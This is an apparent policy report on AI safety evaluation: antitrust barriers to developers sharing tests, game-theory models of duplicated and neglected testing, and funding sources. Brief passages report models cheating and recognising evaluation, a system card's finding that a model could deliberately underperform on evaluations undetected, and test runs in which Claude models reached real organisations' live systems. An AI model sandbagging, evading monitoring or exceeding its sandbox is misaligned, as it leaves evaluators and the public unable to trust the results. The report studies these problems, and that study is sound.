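Schiff and Banks filed an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July 2026, according to the Congressional Record. It would have protected exchanges of information for the purpose of coordinating delays. The version introduced ten days later also expressly protects agreements to delay. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

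The separate House bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no further action by late August. In views the Chamber of Commerce published in mid-November, its experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption, which suggests that none was yet in force.

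The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers' warnings about antitrust had made some companies reluctant to share information about cyber threats. The agencies announced that antitrust was no obstacle to legitimate sharing, and Congress wrote a protection into law 20 months later. Just Security says the law may have changed little about what companies could legally do, but made it far clearer. It gives no figures on whether companies then shared more, which would be the best evidence for repeating the approach. The 2015 law also protects only the sharing of information and related assistance, so its record doesn't show what would happen if competitors could agree to delay their products.

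### Is the law the main obstacle?

Developers and their supporters connect antitrust law with testing. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, says legal uncertainty discourages joint work on threat assessments, testing and safeguards. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, Google executive John Connell welcomed clear rules for collaborating on standards and benchmarks. A company unsure whether a conversation is legal can avoid the risk by not having it, and the researcher who wanted the conversation may not think it worth weeks of discussion with lawyers.

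A recent lawsuit gives developers another reason to worry about competition law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreed slowdown reduces the value of what they pay for. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. In his essay, Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks about a slowdown "or at least enable" them.

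The lawsuit helps explain why Just Security thinks new guidelines wouldn't be enough. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that customers won't. Still, the plaintiffs object to an alleged agreement to slow down, and say they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their argument, as Huamani reports it, doesn't concern sharing a biology test.

The timing of the developers' own projects also suggests that the law is not the main obstacle to sharing evaluations. The Forum's agreement and the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise both came after the agencies withdrew their guidelines. The law did add work, because the Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. But the six companies then shared jailbreaks and developed evaluation datasets without an exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination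 Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that developers have more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests.

A better test of the claim is how developers behave when they don't need an agreement with a competitor. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so A could publish its biology test on its own, or give an unfavourable finding to a government institute or a parliamentary committee. Developers do some of this, but they also redact, delay and refuse, mostly for the same commercial reasons they keep secrets from everyone else. Antitrust law can't explain why a company withholds a report from a committee that has promised to read it in confidence.

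The law therefore looks like a major obstacle to joint delays and joint action against distillation, but a minor one to sharing evaluation methods. Findings about unreleased models fall in between, since both lawyers and sales staff have reasons to object. Just Security itself accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If legal risk is partly an excuse, removing it will show how much developers want to share without making them want to share more.

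### Would developers share if they could?

Economists studied a similar problem when the US government encouraged companies to exchange information about computer security. The five-developer example can illustrate it. Suppose each developer spends x million dollars on finding and fixing weaknesses in its own model, and that a fraction θ of everyone else's work reaches it through sharing. Its protection is

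P = x + 4θx

and its benefit is 20·ln(P) million dollars. As before, each developer stops spending when P reaches 20.

Without sharing, θ is 0 and each developer spends $20 million. If half of everyone's work reaches the others, θ is 0.5 and P is three times what each developer spends, so each spends only $6.7 million. Each developer saves $13.3 million, but its model is only as well protected as before, and the public gains nothing. If all five kept spending $20 million, P would rise to 60 and each would be $22 million better off than without sharing. But each would then be tempted to cut back, since its last dollar of spending would bring it only 33 cents of benefit.

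A also has little reason to send anything. Its protection depends on what the other four send it, so if a finding costs $100,000 to write up, A saves that money by not sharing the finding. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found the same problem in a more general model. Without some additional incentive, each firm will try to use what the others share and hold back its own information. When firms do share, each spends less on security, and overall security can rise or fall.

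Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, information sharing and security investment reinforce each other. Sharing is most valuable when firms sell close substitutes, and larger firms benefit more from it. Chatbots are fairly close substitutes, and the Forum's members are mostly very large companies, so the model suggests they have a lot to gain from sharing.

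Which model fits better probably depends on the information. A jailbreak is much like the security flaws these economists had in mind. B learns what to fix, and A loses little by sharing it, particularly if a scandal at B would make customers distrust all chatbots. If A instead shares a finding that its unreleased model has crossed a danger threshold, B learns how far A has progressed and may have nothing to fix. Developers with full legal freedom would therefore probably exchange more jailbreaks and threat reports, but still withhold many of the findings most useful to others for predicting how dangerous the next models will be.

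A club can put some pressure on members that contribute nothing, for example by threatening to stop sending them reports. To do this fairly, it has to know whether those members are withholding findings or have none to share. Members could agree to report which tests they have run, even if they withhold the results, but the Forum hasn't published any such requirement.

### Safety talks as cover for collusion

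If developers met regularly to discuss unreleased models, they could learn each other's release dates and time their own releases to avoid competing directly. They could also agree on a safety test that is too expensive for a small competitor. If the test costs $5 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a start-up with $10 million might have to give up. The larger developers might sincerely believe that the test was necessary and still profit from the start-up's absence.

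Experienced antitrust lawyers take this worry seriously. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One of them cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and suggested answering requests for business review letters promptly instead. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it didn't name the respondents or say how many there were. But the opposition it reported is somewhat more credible because business lobbies don't usually publish arguments for keeping companies exposed to lawsuits.

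Officials have been harsher. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he isn't hostile to guidance on collaboration in general. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration reacted similarly to the companies' request for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

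These critics mainly object to a broad exemption for a slowdown, and the Schiff–Banks bill is narrower. It requires companies to prove their good faith, and its protection for sharing information doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of price and cost information. Its protection for coordinated delays is easier to abuse. The bill doesn't repeat those exclusions for delays, although companies would still have to show that their exclusive purpose was to reduce risk. If they did, the government could stop a delay only by showing that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Evidence that customers were paying more would not be enough, and because the notices are secret, customers might not know that the companies had agreed to a delay.

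## When nobody assigns the work, what is tested twice and what goes untested?

Developers could help each other just by saying which dangers they plan to test. If they don't know each other's plans, they may test some dangers several times and others not at all.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which a group benefits if at least one member pays for something. Suppose a danger needs one good test that costs c, and each of N organisations gains b > c if any of them runs it. Each would rather pay than leave the danger untested, but would prefer another organisation to pay.

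The organisations would do best to pick one tester. But if they have to decide at the same time without talking, nothing tells them which of them it should be. If they are all alike and follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to test with a certain probability, as if it had rolled a die. Let q be the probability that an organisation stays out. Developer A gets b − c for certain by testing. By staying out, it gets b unless the other N − 1 organisations stay out too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). A will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

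b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Suppose the test costs $2 million and is worth $10 million to each organisation, so c/b is 0.2.

| Organisations | Chance that each one tests | Nobody tests | Exactly one tests | Two or more test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 33% | 54% |
| 12 | 14% | 17% | 33% | 50% |

If there were 100 dangers like this one, five developers would run about 166 tests between them. That is more than enough to test every danger once, yet they would leave about 13 untested and test about 54 at least twice.

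Untested dangers cost the five developers more than duplicate tests do. If they agreed that A would do the test, their combined gain would be $48 million per danger. Without an agreement, it averages $40 million. Duplicate tests account for about $1.3 million of the difference and untested dangers for about $6.7 million, before counting any harm to outsiders.

### Would more testers leave more gaps?

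In this model, a danger is more likely to go untested when more organisations are able to test it. Each newcomer makes the others more confident that somebody else will test, so they cut back by more than the newcomer adds. The chance that nobody tests never rises above c/b, which is 20% here.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all. They could explain this difference by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model.

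*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment in which 648 people, in groups of 3 to about 100, each decided once whether to volunteer. Everyone in a group received €10 if anybody volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. Among groups of three, a third had none when volunteering cost €5, and 59% had none when it cost €8. In the largest group with the €5 cost, about a fifth of the 103 members volunteered, so more than 20 people paid when one volunteer would have been enough.

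If AI testers behaved like these people, adding more of them would produce a lot of duplication and few gaps. But a company that spends months deciding whether to pay millions for a test may act more strategically than someone deciding whether to give up €5. The theory's prediction is also less clear when organisations can choose how hard to try. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) shows that when more effort makes success more likely without guaranteeing it, additional participants can raise or lower the group's chance of success.

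The basic game also rules out communication, but real developers and institutes can talk to each other. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only in a version where players can communicate freely. A could tell the others that it is building a virology test, and they could test something else.

Being able to watch one another helps less than one might hope. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in around two thirds of those they did so only at the last moment. A biology test takes months to design, so an organisation that waits until the last moment to start one will miss the release that the test should have informed.

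Differences in expertise make it easier to see who should act. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), one participant stole from two or five others, any of whom could pay to recover everyone's money. When the cost was the same for every victim, each was less likely to pay in the larger groups. When one victim could pay less than the others, the groups learned over repeated rounds to leave it to that person, and group size stopped mattering.

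SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, probably plays this role in virology. But the participants in the experiment knew who had the lower cost. Developers that keep their methods secret can't tell which of them has the best test, and a newly discovered danger may have no recognised expert.

Reputation can also motivate volunteers. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, told participants that one member of their group had missed out on a $10 bonus and that any of the others could give up a small sum to help. When helping cost $1, 22% volunteered at the first possible moment if donors stayed anonymous, and 36% did if the experimenters announced their names. When helping cost $4, the shares were 15% and 19%. Volunteering that early suggests that they wanted to be the one who helped. The difference at $4 could be chance, while the one at $1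 is more convincing but not conclusive. If prestige works the same way in AI testing, developers will volunteer for cheap tests more readily than expensive ones.

### When is a second test worth paying for?

In the volunteer's dilemma, every test after the first is waste, because one is enough to provide the whole benefit. This assumption is reasonable for building a method. In the earlier biology example, five developers spend $12.5 million in total if each works alone and $4.5 million if they share one design. The extra $8 million buys nothing if the five designs are equivalent.

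*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar argument about the secure environments in which evaluators run their tests. Teams that share an environment could also share the evidence that its controls work, and check only what differs in their own use. The paper leaves the question of how to tell which evidence still applies to future research.

The extra money does buy something if the designs are different, because one test may catch what another misses. Suppose each test has a probability p = 0.3 of missing a real danger. Two tests with independent errors will both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But if every miss comes from a flaw the tests share, such as the same wrong threat model, the second test adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.3. In general,

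P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the tests' misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss together. At ρ = 0.5 the probability is 0.195, so the second test provides half the protection of an independent one.

Suppose two independent teams each design a biology evaluation, and all five developers use both. Designing the evaluations costs $4 million and applying them ten times costs $5 million. The $9 million total is $3.5 million less than the five developers spend working alone, and every model gets two tests instead of one. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the chance of missing a danger in any one model falls from 30% to 9%.

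More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, two independent tests will raise at least one false alarm almost 10% of the time. Developers would need to agree in advance on what to do when results conflict. Otherwise, the developer with the most to lose will be tempted to believe whichever result suits it.

A different organisation hired to repeat a test may still make the same errors. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), based on eight months of work on a shared collection of tests, lists faulty reference code among the problems that individual organisations can't solve alone. Ten laboratories that download the same faulty test may all get the same wrong score, but one correction to the shared code can fix the problem for all of them.

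The model under test can also cause evaluators' errors to correlate. Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when somebody is evaluating them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in experiments that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A model that did this without being pushed could hide the same ability from every evaluator, however different their questions were.

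*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) credits outside testers with greater scale and diversity than developers' own teams, and with independence from commercial ties. Of these, diversity is the one that lowers ρ. An evaluator with no commercial ties to a developer is more likely to report an unwelcome result, but if it uses the developer's test, it will still miss whatever that test misses.

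### Why testers choose the same dangers

Differences in cost can lead developers to duplicate some tests and neglect others, even when every danger matters equally. Suppose each of five developers would gain $2.5 million from knowing the answer to either of two questions. They can answer the first by running an existing virology question set for $25,000, so c/b is 0.01. In the volunteer's dilemma, two or more of them will run it 96% of the time. To answer the second, somebody has to build a cyber test using 20 undisclosed software flaws, which could cost $2 million at the prices Axios reported. That makes c/b 0.8, and nobody builds the test 76% of the time.

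One AI company told Chris Canal, the evaluator who quoted those prices, that its model could simply find new flaws on the open internet. This might be much cheaper, but sending a model to look for weaknesses in other people's live systems creates some of the danger the test is supposed to measure.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason why evaluations bunch around the same risks. Evaluators rewarded for fast progress may concentrate on the more tractable risks and neglect speculative ones. A researcher can turn a set of questions with a clear scoring rule into a publishable paper in a few months. The same time spent on a poorly understood danger may produce no results, or results too hazardous to publish.

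Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) support parts of this explanation. One interviewee called designing new evaluation frameworks "incredibly time consuming". Others named regulatory compliance as a motive for testing. Compliance gives every developer a reason to test what the rules list, but much less reason to look for anything else. The study also found that outside evaluators concentrate on the most prominent and commercially influential models. It covers AI's effects on society rather than weapons or cyberattacks, but the same pressures probably apply to testing for those dangers.

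The market for testing further narrows which dangers get tested. Evaluators that depend on contracts have to offer tests that developers will buy, and developers have little reason to buy tests for dangers that neither customers nor regulators have asked about. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also worried that evaluators with close ties to AI companies might neglect risks such as the concentration of economic and political power.

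### Duplication since 2023

Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned in 2023 that, as the number of evaluators grew, poor coordination could lead them to unnecessarily duplicate work that depends on scarce experts. They thought it would be a mistake, for example, if half of all evaluators studied deception while none studied the concentration of power or models' ability to make long-term plans. Their list of third-party evaluators, which they described as incomplete, came close to this pattern. Three of the six organisations on it studied deception and only one studied biology. None was listed as studying concentration of power or long-term planning, although two were also listed as doing unspecified "other" work.

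They presented duplication as a risk but didn't measure it. Felstead, who lists avoiding "redundant work" among the benefits of sharing between developers, didn't measure it either. Measuring it would require knowing which tests each developer had built, what they cost, and how often they made the same mistakes. Without those figures, the claim that developers waste a lot of money on duplicate tests is plausible but unproven.

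Model reports show that several developers run the same tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that developers used variations of the Virology Capabilities Test and reported on them differently. It also checked how fully each report described its tests. The best-described test in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even counting partial successes, while the best in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23. With so little detail, outsiders can't tell whether two developers have replicated a result or run two different experiments under one name, so the repeated testing loses its main scientific benefit.

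Several developers also rely on the same few evaluators. METR has worked inside Anthropic and has a pilot at OpenAI. The security company Irregular tests OpenAI's models, as it describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It is also an evaluation partner of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

This means one evaluator's mistake can affect more than one company. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of real organisations. The Next Web reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test systems with internet access. OpenAI's incident that summer, the attack on Hugging Face, had a different cause, so there is no sign that this fault spread. More evaluators would reduce the risk, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared that having more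 would also let developers shop around for the most lenient one.

### What still goes untested

Evidence of gaps is stronger, though the most dramatic figures warrant caution. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that developers are asked to consider under the European Union's Code of Practice for AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

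The six benchmarks measured things such as general knowledge, common sense and social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out specialised danger tests, including SecureBio's, which their own survey showed OpenAI and Anthropic using. Their result therefore shows that ordinary benchmarks can't replace dangerous capability evaluations, but it is little evidence of how many such evaluations exist. A year later, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) assembled 19 public benchmarks covering all four of the Code's main risks, including loss of control.

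Developers' published safety frameworks are better evidence of bunching. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 of them and found that nine companies monitored only two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattack and chemical or biological weapons. Most didn't explain why they chose those areas over others. Almost all scored zero on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. A company may do more than its framework promises, but if the frameworks are a fair guide, a danger outside the familiar areas could easily go untested.

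A danger can also go unmeasured because its test has become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two of Irregular's three categories of cyber task, up from 94% and 85% for the previous model, so those two categories can't show any further improvement. In the third, evasion, it scored only 52%. Axios reported that Cisco built its own benchmark for security models because it had no better way to measure them. When existing tests stop being useful, several companies could easily do the same and build similar replacements in private.

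Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives an example from outside cybersecurity. Anthropic tested whether a variant without the usual safeguards could run campaigns to influence people. It scored in the range associated with one of the company's danger thresholds, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. This danger has therefore been tested, but it is still unknown whether the model has crossed the threshold.

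Testing gaps also arise between versions of a model. Companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access they need to reassess the risks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI had not been able to verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

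In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, although the institute had tested Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic says the new model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released. METR and other outsiders tested the model, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. eWeek could not say why the institute's access had changed, but Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after a security incident, which may be part of the reason.

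The volunteer's dilemma doesn't explain these version gaps well. UK AISI was willing to test but lacked access or the chance to finish the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most third-party evaluators have also never been able to examine developers' internal systems while those systems are in use. Dividing up the work would not close these gaps unless the chosen tester also had a right to see the model.

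Gaps in subject matter are easier to close through cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents in which researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. They had an obvious advantage in that language, like the participant in the theft experiment who could recover the money most cheaply, and the joint exercise let them use it.

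## Who should pay for evaluation?

Paying for the missing tests could close many of these gaps. In the earlier example, five developers spend $20 million on shared evaluation methods when $500 million would be best for everyone. The remaining $480 million could come from the developer under test, a pooled industry fund, governments, philanthropists or the sponsor of a prize. But outside money doesn't always add to what developers already spend.

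### Grants and matching

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million towards the shared methods. Each developer still gains 20/G dollars from one more dollar of spending, where G is the total from all sources in millions. The developers therefore still stop when G reaches 20, but they supply only $10 million of it. The grant leaves the total unchanged and in effect gives the five companies $10 million. Economists call this crowding out. A grant raises the total only if it exceeds the $20 million that developers were already paying, at which point it has replaced all of their spending.

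Matching works better because it makes each developer's dollar go further. If the foundation adds four dollars to every dollar from a developer, A's dollar buys five dollars' worth of work. A's benefit from giving one more dollar is then

5 × 20/G

and this falls to one dollar when G reaches 100.

| Outside money | Developers pay | Outsiders pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | Nothing | $20 million |
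| Grant of $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Grant of $100 million | Nothing | $100 million | $100 million |
| Four dollars for each private dollar | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |
| 24 dollars for each private dollar | $20 million | $480 million | $500 million |

The four-for-one match raises evaluation funding to $100 million and costs outsiders $80 million, which is $20 million less than a plain grant would cost to reach the same total. Outsiders' benefit, 400·ln(G), rises by about $644 million.

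These results depend on the shape of the benefit curve. With logarithmic benefits, developers pay $20 million at any rate of matching. If the benefit to each developer were −400/G, which levels off faster, they would still spend $20 million without a match. But the four-for-one match would raise the total only to about $45 million, because developers would cut their own payments to $9 million. If benefits rose with the square root of G, the same match would raise the total from $20 million to $500 million. Nobody knows which curve best describes real evaluation methods, so a funder would do well to start with a modest match and watch how developers respond.

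The $10 million grant displaces an equal amount of developers' spending only if two further assumptions hold. One is that developers care only about total spending, G. Suppose they also want credit for contributing, so that each gets 10·ln(G) from the methods and 2·ln(g) from its own payment g. Without the grant, they again spend $20 million. The grant now displaces only $3.8 million of their spending, and the total rises to $26.2 million.

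The other assumption is that the foundation buys what developers would have bought anyway. If it pays for a laboratory trial that no developer would fund alone, it displaces no private money. A funder with $10 million therefore achieves more by funding work that developers have left undone than by adding to their most popular projects.

One weakness of matching is that developers may relabel their spending. If A describes $1 million of ordinary product testing as a shared method, it collects $4 million from the foundation and the public gets little. The foundation can protect itself by paying only for methods that A has published, or at least given to the other four developers.

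### Money from the developer under test

The largest sums offered in 2026 come from a developer and the company it has hired to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards.

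That averages at least $200 million a year from each company. This is an expected amount, not a budgeted one, and it covers much more than dangerous capabilities, so we can't compare it with the $20 million in the example. But it suggests that a large developer can find substantial funding for evaluation when it wants to.

The worry is that Accenture will depend on the company it is judging. Anthropic recognises this problem and says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company will pay directly for now but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic says it is paying directly because neither source exists yet. Both exist on a small scale, but neither could cover a bill of this size.

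Accenture has other ties to Anthropic besides its fee. Stanciuc notes that it is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Since Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, a report that frightened customers away from Claude might also hurt Accenture's sales. As a heavy user, Accenture has good reason to want faults found, but it may prefer to hear about them in private.

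Direct payment also does little to make methods available to others. A developer that pays for a test can decide in the contract who sees the method and the result. Faculty might carry general lessons from one client to the next, as consultants do, but a competitor would have to hire Faculty to benefit.

### Pooled industry money

Developers already have one small pooled fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts it at just over $10 million and dates its start to October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

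The fund has paid for methods that several developers use. It supported the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The test is the best example so far of pooled money producing a shared evaluation method. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 more grants, worth over $5 million in total. One supports a SecureBio project to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and another supports a Nemesys Insights study of how much AI helps people attack industrial control systems.

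The money funded only 11 of more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some of the rejected proposals were surely weak, but it's hard to believe that they all were. The fund has also become less independent of the companies being tested. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran it until Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now manages the fund itself. The developers finance the Forum, so a grantee that embarrassed one of them might reasonably worry about its next application.

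Voluntary funds also let each developer wait for the others to pay. A compulsory levy prevents this, but it raises total funding only if it exceeds what developers would contribute voluntarily. If each of the five developers must pay a $4 million levy into a fund for shared methods, they will stop contributing voluntarily and the total will stay at $20 million. A levy of $20 million each raises the total to $100 million, the amount the five would choose together.

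AI developers' revenues are large enough for a small levy to fund evaluation. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A 0.1% levy would have raised $17 million from that one company in three months, more than the AI Safety Fund has raised since it began. Four such quarters would raise $68 million, about a third of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture.

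How much a levy raises, and from whom, depends on what it taxes. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter, so a levy on profits would have raised nothing from it. A flat fee per model would fall hardest on small companies, whereas a levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost a start-up with $10 million in sales only $10,000. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company that lets anyone download a powerful model for free may earn little from it and so would pay little towards testing it.

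If everyone paid in proportion to their benefit from evaluation, developers would pay $100 million of the ideal $500 million, because they receive a fifth of the benefit, and taxpayers would pay the other $400 million. If those who create a risk had to pay to control it, as many countries ask of polluters, developers would pay the full $500 million. The second rule seems fairer to people who never chose to use the models, although developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

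*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, uses Germany's TÜV as its guide, a group of inspection bodies dating from the age of steam boilers. It calls for creating trusted third-party institutions before the first disaster instead of after it. But TÜV's example doesn't settle who should pay for AI evaluation. German drivers pay the inspector themselves, and the system works partly because they can't legally keep driving without an inspection.

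### Public budgets

Governments can tax everyone who benefits, so free-riding need not limit their spending, but they have spent modestly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the prices EquiStamp quoted, one cyber test built on 20 undisclosed software flaws would cost between a tenth and a fifth of CAISSI's annual budget.

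OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. This fits the free-rider model, in which every developer wants taxpayers to fund the tests. It also shows that at least one developer doesn't see a stronger public tester as a threat.

A government evaluator doesn't get its income from the companies it tests, but it does depend on ministers or the president. CAISI's staff have recently begun reporting informally to the White House, and some critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre a larger budget, and both effects are possible.

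Public funding doesn't guarantee that results will be published. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, analyse the data and share it with everyone. If a government keeps its AI findings secret, taxpayers have paid for a club good from which they are excluded. Security may justify keeping some findings secret, but it's unlikely to justify withholding every general result.

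Some public money reaches independent evaluators. METR lists UK AISI among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. A non-profit funded by several governments and many donors is harder for any one funder to pressure than an office inside a ministry.

### Philanthropy

Philanthropists can pay for work that neither developers nor governments want. METR's *Why donate?* says independent funding has been crucial to how METR chooses its research. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one of its donor-funded reports, on the risk that AI agents inside companies could operate without authorisation. METR publishes much of its donor-funded research, so other evaluators and governments can use it for free.

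The sums are small beside developers' budgets. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a partly machine-written profile, gives METR's 2025 revenue as $13.6 million and its operating budget as $8.2 million. Anthropic expects to invest at least 24 times that operating budget each year with Accenture. Single gifts can still be large. Epoch AI's *Support us* shows that the funder Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, more than twice CAISSI's annual budget. Epoch AI studies AI progress in general, so only part of this gift is likely to pay for evaluation.

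Evaluators that refuse developers' money find it harder to hire. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who could otherwise work at the leading companies, because it has to judge increasingly complex arguments about how those companies train their models. METR therefore competes for staff with the companies it assesses. A foundation that funds an independent evaluation is partly paying for salaries that developers have bid up.

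Donors can crowd each other out too. A commenter on the same post by Barnes thought METR was probably not the right choice for individual donors, partly because it had won support from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, and so seemed likely to find money elsewhere. Developer A reasons the same way when it learns about the foundation's $10 million. This may be sensible for each donor, but if they all do it, a large grant will increase an evaluator's budget by less than the amount of the grant.

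### Prizes and bounties

A prize pays for a result after somebody has produced it, so the sponsor doesn't have to guess who will do the best work. Prizes suit evaluation methods because one good design can serve everyone. The sponsor can also have the method shared by requiring the winner to publish it or give it to every developer.

Competition can make prizes wasteful. Suppose the sponsor offers $10 million for the best new biology test, and entering costs $2 million. If all teams are equally good, a fifth team expects to break even, since it has a one in five chance of winning. Five teams may therefore spend $10 million to produce one winning test, when a contract could have bought a test for $2 million. The losing designs can still be useful if their errors differ from the winner's, but their makers have no reward for sharing them. Small non-profits may also be unable to risk $2 million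 on a one in five chance.

Bounties pay people for each fault they find, such as a jailbreak. They reverse the usual conflict of interest, because a tester earns money for finding danger and nothing for reporting that a model is safe. Bounties help find faults in safeguards, but they give nobody a reason to estimate the overall risk fairly. If the developer pays on condition of secrecy, its competitors may also leave the same fault unfixed.

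| Source of money | Recent scale | Whom the evaluator depends on | Do others get the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under test | At least $200 million a year each expected from Anthropic and Accenture | The company it is judging | Only as far as the contract allows |
| Industry pool or levy | Just over $10 million in the AI Safety Fund since 2023; about $68 million a year from 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue | Whoever runs the pool | Yes, if grants require it |
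| Public budgets | $10 million a year in the US and about $80 million in the UK | The government | At the government's discretion |
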